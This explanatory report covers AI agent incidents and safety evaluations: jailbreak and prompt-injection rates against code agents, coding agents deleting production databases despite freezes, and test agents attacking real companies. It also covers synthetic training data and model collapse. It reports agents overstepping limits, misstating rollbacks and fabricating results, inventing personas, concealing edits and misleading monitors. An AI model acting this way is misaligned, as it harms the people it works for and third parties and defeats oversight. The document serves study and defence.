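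Chua concludes that the innocent-sounding prompts substantially weaken models' defences, but o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused those prompts more often than the direct ones. A model judge classified every result. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious coding prompts, notes that CIRCLE reports no measure of agreement between raters.

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) ran 57,000 tests with a wider range of goals, including stealing and deleting files. It checked whether files or processes in the test container had changed, because an agent can write that it refuses and run the code anyway. The tests covered Open Interpreter, which gives the model direct access to the computer, and OpenCodeInterpreter, which scans the code first and runs it in a sandbox.

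When requests were in ordinary language, an average of 56.3% of attacks succeeded. Faked conversation history worked 73.3% of the time and manipulated tool output 71.8%, compared with 59.4% for hostile requests typed by the user. Attacks on GPT-5 mini, the newest model, had the lowest overall success rate, at 48.0%.

Ba and colleagues argue that a secure design provides a "safety floor". Their best evidence is that, when GPT-3.5 Turbo ran in both interpreters, the more protected one cut the success rate of faked-history attacks from 87.1% to 66.9%. But across all four types of attack, the rate fell only from 63.2% to 60.0%, and hidden triggers in the system prompt worked more often in the more protected interpreter. The comparison for manipulated tool output is unfair because, in OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers replaced the model's code with their own and gave the model no chance to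 refuse.

Across the six main models, attacks that described a program's steps in words succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for attacks that included the code itself. Ba and colleagues suggest that a model working from a description writes its own version of the code, which a scan for known patterns may not recognise. That fits NVIDIA's experience with filters. But all of these attacks ran inside a container, where an agent can follow an attacker's instructions without harming anything outside, and some were mild, such as listing the files in a folder. The rates measure how often an agent did what the attacker wanted, rather than how much harm resulted.

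### The Replit deletion

Even a perfect sandbox does not protect a database that the code has permission to change. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI agent by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. According to The Stack, the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On about the ninth day of the project, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

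Lemkin had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing. According to SaaStr's account, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. These warnings were text in the model's context window, and Replit had no setting that could enforce a freeze. The agent also had direct access to the live data, because Replit then used one database for both development and the published app. Lemkin hadn't realised this. When some of its queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that destroyed the records.

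When Lemkin then questioned the agent, it described running unauthorised commands, "panicking" at the empty results and ignoring the instruction to wait for human approval, according to Fortune (2025). It also told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. A model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches the real cause. The claim about the rollback was probably a guess, since SaaStr reports that the agent could not read Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

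The Stack criticized Lemkin, pointing out that he never published his full prompts, that "production" overstated what was a quickly built project, and that Replit's quick-start guide explained how to roll back database changes. These are fair criticisms of how he used the product, but reading the guide would have helped him only after the deletion and would not have made his freeze enforceable.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company began separating development databases from production ones. It also promised better rollbacks and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify a production database and can only read a copy of it. If a user removes a production database by mistake, Replit can restore it within seven days.

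The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it changes the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, Replit makes the same change to the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could destroy data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval, so the protection depends on the user understanding the warning. The user also needs to know how to undo a mistake. Replit's ordinary rollback doesn't change the database unless the user selects an extra option, which restores only the development database. Restoring the production database requires a separate procedure.

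### PocketOS and other deletions in 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about a day later, before he knew whether the data was recoverable.

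The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a password mismatch stopped it. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for a credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it allowed every operation on the account. Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. This also deleted the volume's backups, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

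Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules both appear to have prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Its account deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's, although the claim about staging fits the task it was doing.

Railway eventually recovered everything, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. Railway's own article, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, explains that users already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through Railway's website, but deletions made through the API were immediate. The API now has the same delay, and Railway also delays the deletion of backups.

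The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions. Crane writes that it did not. Abdelwahab lists three narrower kinds of access, but concedes that the website did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. In either case, this token could do far more than its owner wanted.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer MCP server, which gives agents short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". That is true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. Railway had already built safeguards into its website, and the agent bypassed them by using the API directly.

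These two cases are the best documented, but there are others. The newsletter AI Eng Simplified reports that in March 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club while cleaning up duplicates it had created. By July, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) described such deletions as a recurring problem. Madden's company, Prisma, makes database software and removed the database reset command from its new version. Nobody has published how many agents have access to production systems, so these reports don't show how often an agent with that access destroys something.

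### Protections outside the model

In both the Replit and PocketOS cases, written rules prohibited the action, but the agent had access that allowed it and no software was in place to stop the deletion. Crane calls such written rules "advisory, not enforcing". The cases differ in which other protections were missing.

| Protection | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and production systems | No, one database served both | Yes, but one token worked in both |
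| Access limited to the task | No | No, a token for web domains could delete data |
| Deletion that the user can undo | Yes, though the agent denied it | On the website but not through the API |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Yes | Not the usual ones, though Railway kept others offsite |
| Confirmation enforced by software | No | No |

Separate databases would have saved Lemkin's records. PocketOS had separate environments but still lost its database, because separation fails when a credential works in both. An agent can search for credentials, so a developer also has to consider every key in the files the agent can read. PocketOS's agent could not have used the token it found to delete the database if that token had been limited to managing domains. A sandbox also helps if it contains only the files for the current task.

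A delay before permanent deletion suits automated systems because nobody has to confirm the request. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts rely on Railway's API acting on a valid request immediately and would stall at a confirmation dialog. With a delay, the data disappears from view immediately but stays recoverable. Forty-eight hours is long enough when a whole database vanishes and customers complain the next morning. However, the delay doesn't help when an agent has overwritten a price list without anyone noticing. The company then has to restore the database to an earlier moment, which also removes genuine orders placed since. If the agent makes the mistake at noon and someone notices at five, restoring the noon version removes five hours of orders.

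Backups need to be protected by credentials that the agent does not have, or one command can delete both the data and the backups. They should also be recent, as PocketOS found when its only usable copy was three months old.

Confirmation works only if the agent cannot supply it. An agent that can send a deletion request can also type "delete" into the next one, so Crane suggests approval through a separate channel such as a text message. The hosting service should write that message from its own records of which application uses the volume. If the PocketOS agent had written the request for approval, it might well have asked to delete a staging volume, and Crane would have had little reason to object.

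Undo periods and backups can restore deleted records, but they can't make a copied customer list secret again, so they are much less useful against an attacker like NVIDIA's red team. An analytics tool therefore needs tighter limits on what it can read and where it can send data. If it runs in a sandbox with no network access and a read-only copy of the sales table, an attacker who takes complete control of the code gets little more than the sales figures, which the tool would have given them anyway.

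## Security tests that reached real people and companies in July 2026

Researchers who test whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack have to give it an attacker's tools, so the test itself has to limit what the agent can do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given those agents internet access. The same month, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real companies during tests built by Irregular, a security firm. Anthropic had thought the models had no internet access.

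### Nineteen actions outside the exercise

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Each agent had to break into a range and retrieve hidden data called the flag. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%), while the other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 runs. These rates are only a rough guide because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

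In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol used real outside accounts and services, including a credential that another lab's agent had left in public, and put attack material on the internet. There is no evidence that the material reached a real target.

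None of the serious attempts succeeded, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code. According to Willison's description of a diagram in AISI's technical report, a member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

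The unsanctioned activity began on July 25 and continued for about three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

### Internet access without rules for using it

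AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They did not escape from a sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block help with attacks. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave as their developers intend needed such instructions.

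Each agent ran in a virtual machine, which isolated it from AISI's other systems but did not protect anyone outside AISI. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. His criticism of the setup is fair, but it doesn't explain why five of the seven models stayed within bounds.

The difficulty of the task probably contributed. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within scope, although it was not. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

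AISI had already seen a milder case. On July 21, four days before the activity began, it published a study of cheating in its cyber tests. In one test, which was also impossible to solve because of a configuration error, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure and set off a security alert. AISI now says that it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

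### A fictional company with a real website

Anthropic began searching its own test records after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that models under evaluation had left an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents across six runs. All three involved Irregular's environments. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

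In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. The table combines its two accounts.

| Model | Runs | What it reached | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Third parties' systems | Attacked after it was unable to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company's live database | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
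| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that installed its malicious package, then a security firm's database | Reasoned that everything was simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | A company's online application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The Opus 4.7 runs went wrong because an invented company in the test scenario shared its name with a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the scenario involved a dishonest employee at that company. Irregular normally checks that such names do not belong to real companies or websites, but it missed this little-known site. The instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in nearly all runs the models stayed there. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching that target, found the real site and attacked it instead, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

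An OpenAI model also attacked a real site that had the same name as its fictional target. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists further incidents involving Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark in Irregular's tests.

Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents. A different name would have prevented the Opus 4.7 attacks but not the other incidents, because Mythos 5 published its package in a public software registry and the research model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses before it found a company it could break into.

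Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even at 1 in 10,000, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of finding an incident. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

AISI's main failure was allowing its agents online without rules for what they could do there. In Irregular's tests, the configuration failed to enforce the intended ban on internet access, and the prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

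### Whether the agents thought the targets were real

In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real companies because they believed the companies were part of the simulation. It has since said this claim was too strong because it relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and added evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, and was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

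AISI's own investigators found a similar pattern when they recreated their test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. Anthropic also found severe overreach and dishonesty in the AISI incident, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

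Clear instructions may therefore help, but testers cannot rely on them. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Newer models do not always behave better, however. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software that other people install (supply-chain attacks) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

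### What a test environment needs

Testers should state in the prompt which systems the agent may attack, what it may use the internet for, and that everything else is off limits. They should also confirm that the agent can solve the task within those limits. AISI has added checks for this.

Network controls then have to enforce the scope. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access instead of allowing it by default. Someone also has to test the controls from outside the agent's machine, for example by checking at the network's edge that a forbidden connection fails. Either Anthropic or Irregular could have found the open connection this way before a run began. Irregular also recommends rechecking invented names before each run, because someone may have registered them as domains since the last check.

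Any credentials in the environment should be created for a single test, have an expiry date, and give access to nothing valuable. Sol's use of another agent's credential shows how a credential left over from one run can spread a problem to the next. Such credentials are not enough by themselves, because agents in both sets of tests opened their own accounts.

Live monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, nearly all of them legitimate. The model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A deterministic check on where each connection goes avoids both problems, because an address outside the range is out of scope however the model explains the connection. Anthropic's new monitors,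 which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

A stop condition could pause the run after a forbidden connection until a person has looked at it. This matters in tests like Anthropic's, where the runs that went wrong lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The agent also needs a way to end the task on its own, which the early version of Opus 4.6 apparently lacked.

Testers need a plan for telling the people affected. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping network records and deciding in advance how the lab and its vendor will divide responsibility for pausing the test, containing the damage, preserving evidence and notifying others. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. OpenAI heard from AISI on August 3, six days after the alert. Delays matter most when an agent has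 stolen passwords, because the owner won't know to change them before learning of the theft.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

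### The case for realistic tests

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A test that is too confined may understate what a model can do, and the developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. A cap on how much computing an agent may use can have a similar effect. AISI has found that raising the cap changes the agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

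This is a much stronger argument for access to particular resources than for an open connection. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but testers can supply local copies or allow access only to approved sites. AISI was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Switching off the developers' filters is easier to justify because the filters hide the ability the test is meant to measure. However, Anthropic points out that this is safe only if the test environment prevents the model from reaching outside systems.

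Confining a test takes more work when it measures whether an agent can research a target or deceive people, because the testers have to build convincing websites and simulated people. A model may also conclude that the setting is fake, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. They reproduced much of the troubling behaviour without involving any strangers, so evaluators can study at least some of it safely.

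### How far the results apply to ordinary use

The AISI figures do not measure how often a deployed agent would attack someone, because the agents had instructions to hack, their filters were off, and most of the incidents came from one model. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when a user has not asked for a cyberattack. It found that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, and that the filters used when Claude Code runs without step-by-step approval would have blocked two. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, Anthropic found no other case as severe as the four it already knew about.

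That search provides little evidence about what customers' agents do. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but this is fairly weak evidence that there has been none, because the companies Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions.

Agents doing routine work can also get stuck and look for a way around the obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did. Using an agent to test a company's own defences is probably the closest match to the July tests, because the task is again to break in and the vendor may have relaxed the filters. If that agent has open internet access, a mistyped address could direct it at someone else's system.

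## Training models on the output of earlier models

Some failures begin before an agent starts working, when a developer trains the underlying model on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. A company that uses the finished model inherits any errors from that training and usually can't inspect the data used.

### Why developers generate training data

Developers train models on the output of earlier models partly because it costs less than human data. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares equal budgets of human and synthetic data for post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions. Ten thousand human samples cost about $13,000, or $1.30 each, and synthetic samples cost orders of magnitude less. A budget of $1,000 buys fewer than 800 human samples, which the researchers considered too few for meaningful training.

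Good human-written text is also running short. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), existing datasets already cover most of the web that software can download. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about a quadrillion tokens of public text, so the shortage is probably of text worth training on.

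Some tasks also have answers that a program can check. A developer can have a model write twenty solutions to a programming problem, run each against a set of tests, and keep the ones that pass, without anyone having to read them. Essays can't be filtered this way because there is no such test of their quality.

### One pipeline, step by step

Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, built FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, by having a small model rewrite web pages. Their work shows where errors can enter at each step.

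In most experiments, the researchers started the pipeline with source pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value, so any bias in the classifier carried over into the data.

The researchers prompted the model to rewrite each page as a maths problem with a worked solution, a table with a question about it, a list of frequently asked questions, or a tutorial. A page about a village festival, for example, contains no maths problem, so the model has to invent one, and it may also invent facts.

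The researchers chose SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to generate the data. Larger generators rarely helped. With the maths prompt, a 1-billion-parameter model produced better training data than a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. But only 68% of the 1,000 SmolLM2 maths outputs checked had a complete solution, and a complete solution can still contain wrong arithmetic.

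Developers can filter out bad outputs with a program that rejects problems with no solution or recalculates the answers, and some use a model as a judge. However, a filter can favour data that produces lower-scoring models. Qwen 3 wrote a complete solution every time, yet models trained on its data scored lower than those trained on data from SmolLM2, a model of the same size. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to "template collapse": 115 of Qwen 3's 1,000 outputs began with the same introduction, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks, which may explain part of its advantage.

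Deduplication then removes repeated texts so that the model isn't trained on copies. A search for exact copies would miss most of Qwen 3's repetition, because the texts share an opening but continue differently.

Finally, the developer trains a model on the result, usually mixed with human text. The researchers trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on the best dataset of ordinary web text gave an average of 13.77, while training on only the web text used for mixing gave 11.82.

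| Format of the synthetic data | Synthetic only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four mixtures scored higher than either of their components alone. Replacing half of the high-quality web text with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99.

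Part of the gain may come from practice with the test format. Many of the benchmarks consist of short questions, and much of the synthetic data consists of questions and answers. In a comparison using SmolLM2's data, the table format raised the score on a reading-comprehension test by 18.72 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the benchmark.

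Developers now use this kind of rewriting on a much larger scale. Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model with public weights, came out in early 2026. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for it, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text and 800 billion of code (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). The model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token collection. If all the synthetic text went into that collection, it made up about 40%. The model scored well on benchmarks, so a model trained with synthetic data on this scale can be capable, but the scores don't measure how much of its ability came from that data.

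### Nine generations of a small model

The best-known warning about synthetic data concerns a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied this with OPT-125m, a Meta language model that was small even at the time. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then read each 64-token block of the articles and predicted the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and produced another, and the process continued for nine generations.

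The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model trained on the real articles scored 34. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The two versions also differed in training length, with five passes through the data in one and ten in the other.

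The average doesn't show the damage to rare content. The generated text became increasingly concentrated on sequences to which the first model assigned high probability. Later generations also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

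Shumailov and colleagues call the whole process "model collapse". In the early stage, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In the late stage, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

### The same process with a normal distribution

A simple calculation with normal distributions shows why the tails disappear first. It starts with n samples from a normal distribution with variance σ². Maximum likelihood fits a new normal distribution to them, with the samples' average as its mean and their average squared distance from that average as its variance. The next n samples come from the fitted distribution, and the process repeats.

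Each fit tends to underestimate the variance slightly. The samples' mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them, so they lie closer to it, on average, than to the true mean. If the original variance is σ² and each fit uses n samples, the expected variance after one fit is (1 − 1/n)σ². Each later fit shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after t generations it is (1 − 1/n)^t σ². With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

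At that variance, the standard deviation is about 0.6 times its original size. A value at least three of the original standard deviations from the mean used to appear about once in 370 samples. If the mean hasn't moved, it now appears about once in 1.4 million.

But the mean does move, because each fit estimates it slightly wrong and the next generation is fitted to data drawn from a distribution centred on that estimate. The expected squared drift equals the variance lost, here 63% of σ², so the mean typically ends up about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started.

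The 37% is also an average over many repetitions, and a few high results pull it up. A typical sequence keeps only about 13% of the variance. Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for a version that corrects the underestimate by dividing by n − 1, which holds the expected variance constant. Even so, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The same thing happens with a repeated bet that gains or loses 50% with equal chance. The gambler breaks even on average, but one win and one loss leave 75% of the stake.

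### Keeping the original data

In these examples, each generation trains only on the previous one's output, except in the runs that kept 10% of the original articles. Developers usually keep their older data, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*

In linear regression, the growth in error depends on whether each generation's data replaces the earlier data or is added to it. Suppose the first model's squared error on new data is E. If each generation trains only on the previous model's output, the error after t generations is E × t, because each generation adds fresh noise and keeps the old. If the data accumulates, the synthetic data from generation i is 1/i of the pool when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted model 1/i as much as it would if the model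 trained on that data alone, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The total is E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²), which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64E.

Part of this benefit might come from having more data, so the researchers also considered a version with no original data but a growing amount of synthetic data from the latest model. There the error grows with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, slowly but without limit. These are the errors as multiples of E:

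| Training data | 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only, fixed amount | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Latest synthetic data only, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Original data plus all synthetic data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. Each generation got worse when newly generated data replaced the earlier data, but error stayed level or fell when the new data was added to it. The models trained on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "original" data was synthetic. Replacement did more damage when the models generated text less randomly. This suggests that Shumailov and colleagues' method, which searched for highly probable continuations, probably made the loss of rare content worse.

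Accumulation worked less well for images. The error of a model that generated faces still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

A developer who keeps all the data also needs more computing power to train each new model. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a compromise in which the pool of data keeps growing but every model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Errors were higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement, and they usually levelled off. They also calculated that, for a normal distribution under full accumulation with 100 samples per generation, the expected variance settles at about 98% of the original, no matter how many generations follow.

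When the budget is fixed, the choice of what to generate also matters. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) found that a new question from real data helped more than another answer to an existing question. The advantage held at every budget in physics but only at larger budgets in mathematics. For the same number of training examples, extra answers to real questions helped more than new questions that a model had generated from the real ones.

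### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance and the loss of rare data. In one experiment on generated images, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Later in 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* reported that the field still had no general definition.

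Schaeffer and colleagues think leading models are unlikely to fail catastrophically, because developers keep human data, improve their filters and train on more data each time. They expect models to lose some rare content but can't say how much or how fast. Their reading of the evidence is reasonable, but keeping a model's error below some limit is a low standard.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes an earlier proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the π²/6 result, because the error can stay bounded without falling as data is added. If each of 100 rounds in the linear model had added new human data, the error would have fallen to less than a hundredth of E. With accumulated synthetic data it rises to 1.63E, so the 99 rounds of extra data have not reduced it.

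FinePhrase's results were much better than either theory suggests, probably because its generator rewrote pages written by people instead of writing from memory. Each output could therefore contain information that the model didn't have.

### Checking generated data

Filtering synthetic data can also add information. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argued that verification is all a developer needs to keep improving models with synthetic data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a verified subset did much better than those trained on unverified data and, in some settings, better than those trained on the full human-written dataset.

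Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degraded badly without a filter, but when an outside verifier accepted or rejected each image, they became sharp enough to resemble those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

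In the long run, however, the model's estimates converge on the verifier's, even where the verifier is wrong. Yi and colleagues proved this for linear regression. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10 and the verifier's judgements centre on 10.5. A model that starts at 12 will improve as it moves towards 10.5, but one that starts at 10.1 will get worse. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model reaches 10.5 but not where it ends up. Unless the verifier is unbiased, early gains level off and may reverse.

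Errors can also pass from one model to the next on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. If the tests for a programming problem don't include an empty list, a filter that uses those tests will accept programs that crash on one. The next model then trains on those programs, and evaluating it with the same tests won't reveal the problem.

### What a developer needs to test

All the other checks depend on provenance records. For each synthetic text, the developer should store the source document, the model and version that wrote it, the prompt and the filters it passed. If a generator later turns out to be faulty, the developer can remove everything it wrote. These records also help trace poisoned examples or hidden traits that a student model has picked up from its teacher. They are easy to keep for a company's own pipeline but not for web pages, whose authors seldom say whether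 a model wrote them. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI companies share information about what their models produce. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies already hold large collections of human text from before generated material became widespread on the web.

Performance on rare cases needs a separate test because averages hide changes in it. Suppose a new model's error rises by half on texts in one dialect, which make up 1% of the data. If the error was originally the same on all texts, the average rises by only 0.5%. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little online text and marginalised communities may suffer earlier and more severely than others.

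The developer should therefore choose important rare categories in advance and count them in both the human and the synthetic data. The samples have to be large. If a category appears once in 10,000 texts, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, so finding none is weak evidence that the category has disappeared. A sample of a million should contain about 100, enough to make a drop to 50 clear. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast the chance that a generator's coverage of rare cases will fall below a set level within a given number of generations. It measures coverage separately from quality because a generator can write excellent examples of common cases and no rare ones.

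Testing on held-out human text shows whether the model still handles what people write. The developer must keep this text out of the training data, the prompts and the filters. It should include ordinary prose as well as questions and answers, or the test would miss losses like the one on HellaSwag. It must also be written by people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so testing on it could show only whether later models still resembled those two. It also helps to compare the model with one trained only on human text, using the same amount of computing.

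Contamination checks look for test questions that have leaked into the training data. Niklaus and colleagues searched for runs of words shared with their benchmarks and found matches in 735 documents per billion tokens of rewritten text, compared with 841 in the original web pages. They take this as evidence that leaks didn't cause the higher scores. But the search can miss leaked questions that were paraphrased in the rewriting, so the number of matches would probably fall somewhat even if every leaked answer were still there. A search by meaning would catch more of these paraphrases. A stronger check is to write new test questions after the training data is complete.

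## Hidden traits and poisoned examples in generated training data

Generated data can change a model in ways that nobody would notice by reading the data. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

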